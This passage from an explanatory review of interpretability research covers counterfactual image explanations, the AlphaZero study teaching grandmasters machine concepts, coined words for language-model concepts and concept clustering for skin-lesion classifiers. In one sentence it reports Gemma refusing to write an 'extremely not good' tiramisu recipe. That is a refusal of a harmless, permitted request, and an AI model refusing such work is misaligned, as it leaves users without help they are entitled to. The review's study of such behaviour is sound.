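Matsui and colleagues then translated maps repeatedly towards one task, up to eight times. In some cases, a fine texture emerged that was hard to see in the original. For 12 randomly chosen maps, they isolated the texture by subtracting the third image in the series from the eighth. When they added each texture to all 518 maps set aside for testing, the maps looked almost the same as before, but the classifier assigned an average of 55.0 per cent of them to the texture's task, compared with the one in seven expected by chance. This percentage varied widely between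 textures, with a standard deviation of 26.1 percentage points.

The researchers doubt that these textures reflect biologically important activity and suspect that they show the classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples. An analyst who judged the amplified change only by its effect on the classifier might have mistaken it for a discovery about the brain.

Matsui and colleagues added the texture to real maps but did not measure whether it occurs in them naturally. Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured colours in real photographs but did not alter the fovea alone to see how the classifier responded. A change could pass either test and fail the other. The missing measurement for the brain maps could be made simply by multiplying each unaltered map by the texture, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. If the totals were higher for people doing the task associated with the texture,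 the texture would reflect a real regularity in the data, even if nobody could see it. Otherwise, it would more likely be a quirk of the classifier or the generator.

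## Teaching people a concept that has no name

To measure a change, researchers need some idea of which property to measure. If they have none, they can still sort examples by how strongly the change appears and show them to people until those people can recognise it in new cases. Chess coaches teach in much the same way, by having students solve several puzzles on one theme so that they learn to spot it in other positions.

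The most thorough attempt to teach people unnamed machine concepts is the AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues. They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that no player had described, then tried to teach them to grandmasters through puzzles.

### Finding concepts in rejected lines of play

Before it moves, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compare the line of play it prefers with a worse line from the same position. They assume that some concept is more present in the preferred line, and look for a vector *v* that represents it in the activations at one layer of the network:

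$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad \text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \ \text{for all } t\le T$$

Here *z_t⁺* and *z_t⁻* are the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively, and *T* is the number of moves compared. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require some minimum gap. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which makes it harder for a vector to fit by accident.

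They ran the search on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They focused on late layers, where AlphaZero's games had spanned more directions than human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) offers some support for this choice. Using a different chess network, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could read human concepts such as control of the centre from early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent.

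The two lines of play resemble a counterfactual pair because they start from the same position and the concept is supposed to explain why AlphaZero prefers one of them. But a counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, whereas here the input, the starting position, stays the same and the two lines may soon have little in common. However, every position in both lines could arise in a real game, so there are no artefacts from a generator.

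One of the puzzles contains something closer to a true counterfactual. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The resulting positions differ only in that pawn. With the pawn on h6, White can sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but if the pawn is not on h6, White is lost.

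The concept that this puzzle shares with others is harder to describe than the difference of one pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that it involves using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but that description would fit many chess games. They warn that such descriptions may not capture the full idea.

### Testing whether a concept can be taught

The search produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or patterns that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, whose preferred move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The researchers trained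 it to imitate the teacher on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

A control group of students was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes did better on new prototypes, as intended, and also on random positions, so they must have learned something about good play in general as well as the particular concept.

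The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and again from those for AlphaZero's games:

$$\text{novelty}(v)=\min_{\beta}\Bigl\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Bigr\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Bigl\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Bigr\|^2$$

The vectors *u^h* come from the human games and *u^a* from AlphaZero's, *k* is the number of directions used, and β and γ are the best-fitting weights. A positive score means AlphaZero's games give the closer reconstruction. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

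Both filters use AlphaZero in place of people. The novelty test, like the comparison of ranks, could label an idea as new when grandmasters know it but seldom play it. The teachability test is a sensible way to discard useless vectors before taking up an expert's time, but a person may still be unable to learn a concept that a network learns easily. A student network can go through its examples 50 times, while each grandmaster saw four solved puzzles per concept.

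### The grandmasters' results

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept, so they had to work out each concept themselves.

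| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last increase as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 of 16. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. For the concept with the bishop move, the player solved none of four puzzles before and two of four after.

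Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for 8 concepts, fell for 2 and stayed the same for 3, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be real, but the evidence is weaker than reported. If rises and falls were equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 scores that changed would be rises about 5 per cent of the time.

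The study also had no control group of players. Someone who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may start looking for surprising moves, whatever concept the moves illustrate. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think world champions are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. The problem is still worth taking seriously because, in their own experiment with networks, student networks trained on prototypes also improved on unrelated positions. To separate learning a concept from looking for surprising moves, the researchers could have shown other players AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, or tested each player on a concept nobody had taught them.

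The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept. The study gives reasonable evidence that studying AlphaZero's solutions helped these players find AlphaZero's moves in similar puzzles, and weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts.

### Learning to tell sex from medical images

Medical images offer a simpler test, because a classifier can recognise a patient's sex in some images where specialists cannot. Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, trained a network that identified sex correctly in 95.9 per cent of 1,531 hand X-rays. Two radiologists were tested on 50 X-rays that the network had classified correctly with full confidence. They then studied other X-rays labelled with the patient's sex (70 for one radiologist and 120 for the other), along with heatmaps and related training images, and retook the test.

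The first radiologist scored 58 per cent both times. The second scored 46 per cent before and 42 per cent after. They discussed what they had seen and found no pattern that separated the sexes.

The result is discouraging, but the training was a weak version of teaching by example. The heatmaps showed only which parts of the image the network relied on, and the radiologists were asked to find and describe features rather than practise guessing with immediate correction. The test also had only 50 images. Someone guessing would get 32 or more right about 3 per cent of the time, so a radiologist would have needed to score about 64 per cent to stand out clearly from chance.

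Delavari and colleagues had more success with photographs of the retina. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling a patient's sex, and no better than 31 people without their expertise. The researchers then taught the ophthalmologists to recognise the retinal features from the study, and their performance rose significantly (*p* < 0.001), with an effect size of 2.63.

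A large effect size need not mean high accuracy. If the scores varied by about 5 percentage points, an effect size of 2.63 would be a gain of about 13 points. The measurements suggest that someone who counted vessel nodes perfectly and used nothing else would classify about 56 per cent of photographs correctly. Using all five confirmed measurements would give about 61 per cent at best if they were independent, and less in practice because several concern the same vessels. Scores well above 61 per cent would mean the ophthalmologists had picked up something else or the test photographs showed unusually clear differences.

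The two studies differ in too many ways to show which kind of teaching works better. The ophthalmologists learned features that researchers had already described and measured, whereas the radiologists had to find the difference themselves. The radiologists' task is closer to learning an unnamed concept, and the result of that study was negative.

### Coining words for machine concepts

People who can recognise a change still need a way to refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues want their new words for machine concepts to combine with existing ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A good word is also neither too specific, like one for the exact arrangement of the chairs around a particular table, nor too broad to be informative, like "thing".

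A new word may also keep people from assuming they already understand a concept. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity was related to whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept *sentiment_M*, with *M* for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

They accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They think a word can work only if the concept is just beyond what the learners already know, which is also why the chess study recruited world champions.

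So far, experiments on coined words have taught them to language models rather than people. The researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjust only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. In one of the first experiments, Gemma, a language model from Google, scored several of its own answers to each question. The researchers then trained the new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that it stood for what Gemma rates as good. When prompted for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompted for the opposite. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused, which could teach a reader that Gemma tends to rate refusals poorly.

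In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words for the language model Gemma, each standing for a property of its answers, such as being short, flattering or deliberately wrong. On new questions, the words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description. The descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, but the first one-word synonym Gemma gave for each word closed only 25 per cent. A word that made Gemma use "like" very often closed the whole gap, but its description closed only 32 per cent.

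One of Gemma's synonyms made little sense to people. It gave "lack" for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. A word can therefore control a model reliably even if people can't tell what it means, and these experiments don't show whether people could learn such words.

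A coined word is useful only if people apply it to the same cases. Two ophthalmologists who learn an invented word from the same retinal images may both use it confidently while one attends to the colour of the vessels and the other to the background. Examples alone can mislead, as with the VGG-16 dimension that looked like "animal" but included cages. Teaching sets should therefore include near misses, which are images that look like good examples but have a low value for the concept.

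Researchers can check consistency by teaching people the concept separately and measuring their agreement on new images with Cohen's kappa. But people can be consistent without having learned the right concept. The second radiologist in the study by Yune and colleagues gave the same answer in both tests for 76 per cent of the X-rays, well above chance, but was wrong more often than right. That reader probably used a fairly stable criterion unrelated to the patient's sex.

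### Recognition on new cases

The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very interesting", but players could say this without being able to use them. The puzzles the grandmasters solved afterwards are better evidence that they had learned the ideas. Likewise, a clinician who feels that an animated change has become clear may still be unable to find it in an ordinary photograph.

Researchers could teach people an unnamed StylEx attribute by showing them pairs of images, one with the attribute raised and one with it lowered, and telling them after each guess whether they were right. The test should use unaltered photographs of other patients, because people might learn to recognise traces of the generator. Researchers can use StylEx's encoder to find photographs with high and low values of the attribute, then ask learners to tell them apart. Fewer than 5 per cent of people would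 get at least 59 of 100 right by guessing.

A second group should have the same amount of practice with a decoy attribute that barely affects the classifier, then take the same test. If both groups improve equally, practice with the images explains the gain. Repeating the test a few weeks later, with photographs from another clinic, would show whether people retain the concept and can recognise it in images from a different camera.

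## Grouping many counterfactuals into recurring concepts

People can study a few dozen counterfactuals one at a time, but generators can produce far more. A research group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence generated seven counterfactuals for each of 23,868 photographs of skin lesions, giving about 167,000 pairs of photograph and counterfactual. If a classifier relies on a limited number of concepts, the same changes should recur across these pairs, and software can look for them without labelled examples.

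The group published two methods for this, CDCT and CDLC, and tested both on the same classifier. The classifier, a standard image network called ResNet-50, sorts photographs into eight diagnoses, including melanoma, two other skin cancers and naevus (an ordinary mole). The full collection contains 29,468 photographs from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

### Searching one dimension at a time

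*Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced CDCT. A diffusion model, guided by the classifier, changes each photograph to show each of the other seven diagnoses, taking ten steps for each. As in DiME, the classifier receives a cleaned-up estimate of the image at every step. The researchers save these estimates as a trajectory, a series of images leading from the original to the finished counterfactual. With ten intermediate images and one final image per diagnosis, plus the original, there are 78 images per photograph and 1,861,704 in total.

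Varshney and colleagues then trained a variational autoencoder on all these images, which compresses each image into 512 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A penalty makes the numbers vary more independently, so that each might control one property, but a heavy penalty makes the rebuilt images less exact. They favoured exact images over independent numbers because skin diagnosis depends on fine textures. As a result, one of the 512 numbers strongly affected every diagnosis and changed the images in ways they could not interpret.

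CDCT's last step adapts AttFind, the search method from *Explaining in Style*, and sets each number in turn to seven values between −3 and 3. The numbers that raise a diagnosis's probability most on average become its concepts. Unlike AttFind, CDCT keeps a number that raises the probability whether it goes up or down. Such an effect could reflect a real signal or just damage to the image.

Most of the concepts it found were simple changes of colour. Redder images made naevus more likely in 83.7 per cent of test photographs, and paler images made basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, more likely in 80.3 per cent. Adding dark corners made melanoma more likely in 73.0 per cent. Earlier research had identified dark corners as a bias in the ISIC photographs.

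Varshney and colleagues also measured colours in the original photographs. On average, the skin around naevi had the highest red values of any diagnosis, and basal cell carcinomas had the least saturated colours. The colour changes therefore reflect real patterns in the collection, although these may come from cameras and lighting rather than disease.

The paper also claims to have revealed "previously unknown biomarkers". In its main example, a white patch at the centre of the lesion made dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, more likely in 65.2 per cent of photographs. Dermatologists already knew of this sign, but the evidence that a neural network uses it was new, according to the paper.

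### Clustering the differences

A search that changes one number at a time will miss any concept that requires several numbers to change together. The group's second method, CDLC, looks for such combinations. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, keep only the original photograph and the final counterfactual. They encode both and subtract one code from the other:

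$$\Delta z = z_{cf}-z_f, \qquad \tilde z=\frac{\Delta z}{\lVert \Delta z\rVert}$$

Here *z_f* is the code of the original, *z_cf* that of the counterfactual, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. Whatever the two codes share cancels out, so Δ*z* describes only the change. Dividing by the length keeps only the direction of the change.

Suppose each code had only two numbers, and two pairs gave the differences (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both have length 5, so dividing them by their length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average, (0.7, 0.7), is slightly shorter than 1, and dividing it by its length gives (0.707, 0.707), the centre of a cluster containing the two pairs. A third pair with the difference (−8, 6) becomes (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so it would probably belong to another cluster.

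The clustering algorithm spherical *k*-means does this for thousands of vectors. It starts with *K* directions and assigns each vector to the direction with which it makes the smallest angle. It then replaces each direction with the normalised average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps. The final directions are the concept directions, vectors in latent space that should each add one concept. To see what a direction *c* does, the researchers add α*c* to the code of a new photograph, where α sets the size of the change, and decode the result.

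Discarding the size of the change gives faint and strong versions of a concept equal weight. But it gives the same weight to a pair whose images hardly differ, even though the direction of that change may be mostly noise.

Averaging many pairs removes accidental flaws, because they point in different directions and cancel out. But if the generator makes the same mistake every time, the mistake remains after averaging and looks like a concept.

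Varshney and colleagues chose *K* separately for each diagnosis using the silhouette score, which is high when vectors lie close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. This gave five to eight clusters per diagnosis and 50 in total.

### What the success rates measure

The main results cover six of the 50 directions, each for a different diagnosis. The success rate is the share of test photographs in which moving along the direction raised the probability of the diagnosis. The next column, from a separate test, gives the share of photographs in which at least one of the diagnosis's directions raised the probability by at least 5 percentage points.

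| Diagnosis | Name given to the direction | Success rate | Any direction adds 5 points | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Purplish core pigmentation | 70.5% | 78% | 0.97 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Reddish core with blue-grey dots | 83.6% | 69% | 0.82 |
| Benign keratosis | Blotchy pigmentation with irregular texture | 81.1% | 85% | 0.92 |
| Dermatofibroma | Central pinkish veil with asymmetric intensified pigmentation | 85.4% | 57% | 1.00 |
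| Vascular lesion | Central purplish veil | 84.6% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | White structures with irregular vessels | 70.5% | 41% | 0.64 |

The success rates of 70 to 85 per cent count any rise, even from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. For squamous cell carcinoma, a single direction succeeded in 70.5 per cent of photographs, but all five directions together produced a rise of at least 5 points in only 41 per cent. If both tests used the same values of α, at least 29 per cent of all photographs counted as successes with a rise of less than 5 points. The paper states in its introduction that the directions "reliably flipped classifier predictions", but does not report how often they changed the decision.

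The success rates also need a comparison with random directions of the same length, which the paper does not include. A random direction could succeed more than half the time. If the classifier is almost certain that a photograph shows a naevus, the other seven diagnoses have probabilities near zero, and almost any damage to the image could raise them.

The choice of α makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Varshney and colleagues tried five values of α for each direction, and the one they chose always had the highest success rate, apparently on the same photographs. For squamous cell carcinoma, success rose from 51.5 per cent with the weakest push to 70.5 per cent with the strongest. For melanoma, it fell from 70.5 to 63.5 per cent as the push grew stronger. This is odd, since more of a sign of melanoma should make the diagnosis more likely. Perhaps the stronger push made the images unrealistic.

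The TCAV scores are better evidence that the classifier uses some of the directions, but they depend on which layer is tested. The melanoma direction scored 0.97 in the last layer tested and between 0.31 and 0.46 in the four earliest, where a small push towards the concept would usually lower the melanoma score. It is reasonable to give the last layer more weight because it is closest to the decision. For squamous cell carcinoma, the score in the last layer was 0.64 ± 0.18, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5.

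CDLC found no reliable direction for naevus. The researchers suspect that it had too few pairs, because naevi dominate the training photographs and only photographs of other diagnoses can become naevus counterfactuals. CDCT had found that reddening the image makes naevus more likely, so the classifier responds to at least one consistent change that the clustering missed.

CDLC's reported savings in storage and time cover only part of the work. For melanoma, it cut storage about 4.6-fold, from 314 megabytes to 69. Clustering took about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, while CDCT's search took about 5.3 times as long, or 80 minutes, on a graphics processor. However, generating the counterfactuals took more than 40 hours with either method, and CDLC took about an hour longer than CDCT for both steps combined. CDLC probably still saves time overall, because CDCT also has to train its autoencoder,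 but the paper doesn't report how long that takes.

### How distinct the directions are

The eight melanoma directions overlap heavily and are mostly variations on one change. Varshney and colleagues measured the overlap with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. CDLC's codes contain 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0. The melanoma directions have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.68, which implies that their cosines with the average of all eight have a mean of about 0.85.

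Using fewer clusters does not help, since four melanoma clusters overlap just as much (0.69). The values for the other diagnoses in the table range from 0.39 for basal and squamous cell carcinoma to 0.62 for vascular lesions.

The shared part might be what the classifier treats as the general appearance of melanoma, or something the generator adds whenever melanoma is the target. Subtracting the average difference from every pair before clustering would show whether the eight directions represent anything distinct beyond the shared part. The paper does not report this test.

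Spherical *k*-means also returns as many centres as requested, whether or not the data contain clusters. Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Initialization Bias in Spherical K-means*, studied its behaviour on pure noise, with vectors spread evenly in all directions. If the algorithm starts from two perpendicular directions, each centre still has a cosine of 0.71 with its starting direction after one update on a very large sample. With a fixed number of dimensions, the centres stay closer to their starting directions as the number of centres grows. Much of this resemblance remains when the data contain a weak signal.

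Their analysis deals mainly with a single update and does not cover image differences. The melanoma differences can't be pure noise, because then the centres would not share a common direction. But how the algorithm divides this common change into eight may still depend on where it started. Varshney and colleagues mention that the directions change with *K*, while their combined effect on the classifier stays about the same. This stability is enough for someone who only wants to influence the classifier's output, but treating each direction as a concept requires the directions themselves to be stable, because a concept should not disappear when *K* changes from seven to eight.

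Repeating the clustering from different random starts would show which directions appear every time. Each run takes only about 15 minutes.

### A hue that appears for every diagnosis

Many of the directions add a pink or violet hue, regardless of the diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues offer three explanations: the generator may be biased towards these colours, the classifier may have learned misleading correlations with colour, or the colours may be real signs of disease. They say they do not interpret colour changes alone as concepts, yet four of the six names in the table include red, pink or purple. They leave the necessary checks, such as repeating the analysis in greyscale, for future work.

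The hue is unlikely to be a specific sign of any one diagnosis. The eight probabilities add up to one, so a hue that appears for both vascular lesions and dermatofibroma cannot separate the two. It could still separate both from naevi, which are much more common.

Research on language models faces the same difficulty. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that represents a model's tendency to decline to answer. Earlier studies compared the model's activations on two separately collected sets of questions, so the resulting direction could reflect any other difference between the sets. The paper instead uses pairs of questions that share a template and differ only in the phrase that should make the model abstain. Image counterfactuals can't follow such a template, so a hue that the generator adds to every counterfactual becomes part of every difference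 between an image and its counterfactual.

The encoder may also contribute to the hue. CDLC's main encoder comes from the diffusion model and represents each picture as a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers per cell. Adding a concept direction therefore changes the same cells in every photograph, wherever the lesion is. Fine structures such as dots and vessels appear in different places in each photograph, so averaging thousands of differences will tend to blur them and leave broad patches of colour. This might also explain why four of the six names include "core" or "central", since lesions usually lie near the middle of the picture.

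The researchers repeated the analysis with CDCT's encoder, which has no such grid. For melanoma, the direction they show darkened the edge of the lesion, whereas the main encoder's direction added purple to the centre. For basal cell carcinoma, the lesion lost pigment and its border became softer, with no blue-grey dots. The classifier and the method of generating counterfactuals were the same, so the concept an analyst sees depends partly on the encoder. The results in Wachter and colleagues' student-grades example similarly depended on the choice of distance.

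Two experiments would help find the source of the violet hue. One is to move a photograph along a direction, restore its original colours and see whether the probability returns to its starting value. The other is to have the generator turn photographs of naevi into naevi. Because the diagnosis doesn't change, any violet that appears must come from the generator or the encoder.

### Whether one direction shows one concept

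Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, give a reason to doubt CDLC's assumption that adding the same vector to different photographs produces the same visible change. They make many small random changes to a single image's code and record how the classifier responds to each decoded image. A small network learns to predict these responses, and its gradient gives a direction that should change the decision. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on classifiers whose internal workings are hidden.

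One such direction changed the decision for 96 to 97.5 per cent of a set of face photographs, depending on the task. On chest X-rays, the figure was 75 to 91 per cent, depending on the condition. But Sobieski and Biecek struggled to name one attribute that the age direction changed in every face. In one woman it changed the skin and the area around the mouth, while in two men it mainly changed the upper lip. When they started from five other images, the directions had visibly different effects but worked almost equally often. A direction can therefore reliably change a classifier's output without corresponding to a single visible attribute.

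Another approach, also used in DISSECT, is to train the directions to be distinct. *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) builds a latent space that includes the classifier's output, much as StylEx does, but with a diffusion model. It then learns several directions together. The training rewards each direction for having a similar effect on different images, and penalises different directions for having similar effects. Finally, *DiffEx* ranks the directions by how much they change the classifier's output.

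On microscope images of breast cancer cells, three directions showed different effects of a drug, such as fewer nuclei or the loss of the cytoplasm around them. On images of another cell type, treated with a drug that scatters a structure called the Golgi apparatus, every direction showed the same scattering. Bourou and colleagues suggest this happened because the images contained too few colour channels. Another possible explanation is that the scattering was the only difference the classifier used. The number of directions is a setting of the method, so it is weak evidence of how many concepts a classifier has.

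These methods are easier to judge when the right answer is known in advance. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) creates such a test by merging two attributes of celebrity photographs, such as blond hair and a fringe, into one class. The method clusters the codes of the images in that class and finds a direction towards each cluster. If it works, one direction should add blond hair and the other should add a fringe. Across four pairs of attributes, a separate network detected the intended attributes in 83 per cent of the altered images, compared with 53 per cent for DISSECT.

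This test was fairly easy, because Jain and colleagues knew that there were two attributes and asked for two clusters. DifCluE also groups images rather than the differences within counterfactual pairs, so it can find varieties within a class that a particular classifier does not distinguish. Researchers could test CDLC in a similar way by adding one artificial mark to half of the melanoma photographs and a different mark to the other half, training a classifier on them and checking whether CDLC finds a separate direction for each mark.

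*GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas and Palpanas, 2026) also addresses overlap, but for time series (measurements over time) rather than images. It generates counterfactuals that would move a time series from one cluster to another, then selects a small set to represent them all. The selection uses minimum description length, a principle that favours the shortest adequate description of the data. Under this principle, a counterfactual that repeats what the others show adds length without explaining more, so the summary leaves it out. A similar rule might reduce the eight melanoma directions to one or two.

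### Names without clinicians

Both skin studies extract concepts automatically but name them by hand. Varshney and colleagues named theirs by comparing the altered photographs with descriptions in the dermatological literature, and no dermatologist checked the names. The names can make the directions seem better established than they are. A reader could easily assume that the "central purplish veil" has the same standing as the similar-sounding blue-whitish veil, a recognised sign in dermatology. The researchers say that only clinical review can show whether their directions are medical signs, quirks of the dataset or something new.

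A different method, also called DiffEx, names its concepts before testing them. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) show sample images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model lists attributes from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". An image editor adds each attribute to a set of photographs, and the method keeps the attributes that most affect the classifier. Kazimi and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the manual labelling that StylEx requires. But like TCAV, the method can test only concepts already on its list.

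## Writing the labels with language models

Clustering finds changes that recur across many counterfactual pairs, but a person still has to name each change. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to name them instead. The method turns a collection of counterfactual pairs into short general rules, such as "class 1 contains a red metal object", and then edits images to test whether the classifier follows each rule. Because the method starts from counterfactuals, the classifier determines which changes the language models are given to name.

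### From image pairs to proposed rules

GIFT's first stage generates a counterfactual for each of about 100 to 150 images. It uses OCTET for scenes made up of separate objects and a diffusion method called ACE for faces.

The second stage is change captioning, in which a model receives both images of a pair and describes what differs. For pictures of simple shapes, Zablocki and colleagues use a captioner trained on such pictures, which might describe a small yellow matte ball becoming metallic. For photographs, they use Pixtral-12B, a general vision-language model, with one hand-written caption in the prompt as a guide. Its captions list up to about a dozen differences, some of which aren't in the images.

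A single caption is consistent with several explanations of the classifier's decision. If a red metal ball turns brown and the decision changes, the classifier may be detecting red objects, red metal objects or brown ones. In the third stage, a language model therefore receives all the captions and the direction of each decision change, and proposes rules that would account for them. The prompt contains no images and identifies the classes only as 0 and 1. It also includes a warning that the captions are noisy and an instruction to look for factors that appear consistently.

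The number of pairs this takes depends on the quality of the captions. For the simple shapes, three pairs were enough for the language model to propose the right rule. For driving scenes, where the captions were longer and less accurate, it needed about 20.

### Adding and removing a concept

The captioner and the language model can both make mistakes, so the fourth stage checks the proposed rules against the classifier. It begins with a cheap test of correlation on 200 unaltered images, half from each predicted class. Another vision-language model answers yes or no to whether each image contains the concept *c*. The researchers then compute what they call directed information:

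$$DI(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}$$

*H(c)* is the uncertainty about whether an image contains the concept, and *I(c;y)* is how much knowing the classifier's decision *y* reduces that uncertainty. A score of 1 means the decision shows for certain whether the concept is present, and 0 means it gives no information about this.

Dividing by *H(c)* makes the test easier for rare concepts to pass. A concept that appeared in only 5 of the 200 images would score 15 per cent if all five had the same predicted class, although it could explain very few decisions. For faces, a concept needed a score of 15 per cent to go on to the next test.

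That test is an experiment. An image editor that follows written instructions adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it, and the classifier evaluates the results. The average change in the decision is the Causal Concept Effect (CaCE), a measure that Goyal, Shalit and Kim had proposed in 2019:

$$CaCE_c=\frac{1}{|X|}\Bigl(\sum_{x\in X_0}\bigl[M(x^{+c})-M(x)\bigr]+\sum_{x\in X_1}\bigl[M(x)-M(x^{-c})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

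Here *M* is the classifier's decision, 0 or 1. *X₀* contains the images without the concept, *X₁* those with it, and *X* all of them. *x⁺ᶜ* is an image edited to add the concept, and *x⁻ᶜ* is an image edited to remove it.

Suppose someone tests the label "wide vessels" on ten retinal photographs that a classifier sorts into healthy (0) and ill (1). Six photographs lack wide vessels, and widening the vessels changes the decision from healthy to ill in two of them. The other four have wide vessels, and narrowing them changes the decision from ill to healthy in three of them. The effect is (2 + 3) / 10, or 0.5.

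Now suppose that widening the vessels in another of the six had changed the decision from ill to healthy. That image would contribute −1, and the effect would fall to 0.4. Zablocki and colleagues report a second score, which estimates the probability that the concept is both necessary and sufficient for the class. It counts only changes in the expected direction, so it would stay at 0.5. If the two scores differ, some edits changed the decision in the opposite direction.

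Finally, a person can combine several rules into one and test it the same way. The researchers tried having the language model refine the rules by itself, using the scores as feedback, but found the early results unsatisfactory.

### Recovering a known rule

To test whether GIFT gives correct answers, Zablocki and colleagues trained classifiers on rules they had chosen. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes containing up to ten objects of various colours, shapes and materials. They trained a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer (ViT) on each of six rules, which gave 12 classifiers. They counted a trial as a success if the true rule had the highest effect among those the language model proposed.

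| True rule: the image contains a… | Effect, ResNet-34 | Effect, ViT | Rule proposed from separate captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyan object | 62.2% | 63.1% | for neither network |
| purple object | 71.2% | 70.2% | for both |
| metal object | 24.2% | 37.4% | for both |
| rubber object | 29.8% | 30.8% | for neither |
| red metal object | not proposed | 70.7% | for neither |
| yellow rubber object | 67.2% | 71.7% | for neither |

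GIFT succeeded in 11 of the 12 trials. In the other, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately, with effects of 42.9 and 11.6 per cent. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect rose to 61.6 per cent.

The last column comes from an ablation, a test in which researchers disable one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The language model received a separate description of each image instead of captions describing the change in each pair, and it proposed the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. Separate descriptions of a crowded scene may both leave out the one object that changed, so comparing the images directly is an important part of the method.

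The image edits seem to matter less in this test. The full list of proposed rules shows that directed information alone would also have ranked the true rule first in all 11 successful trials, though for two of those classifiers the language model proposed only one rule. In CLEVR, objects of different colours and materials appear in many combinations, so a wrong rule is unlikely to correlate strongly with the decision. Edits should be more useful where concepts tend to occur together, as in medical images.

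### Why a correct rule can score 24 per cent

The classifiers were at least 96 per cent accurate on their validation images, so they followed their rules closely. With perfect edits, the true rules should therefore have scored close to 100 per cent. But "metal object" scored only 24.2 per cent for the ResNet, even though its directed information was 88.9 per cent.

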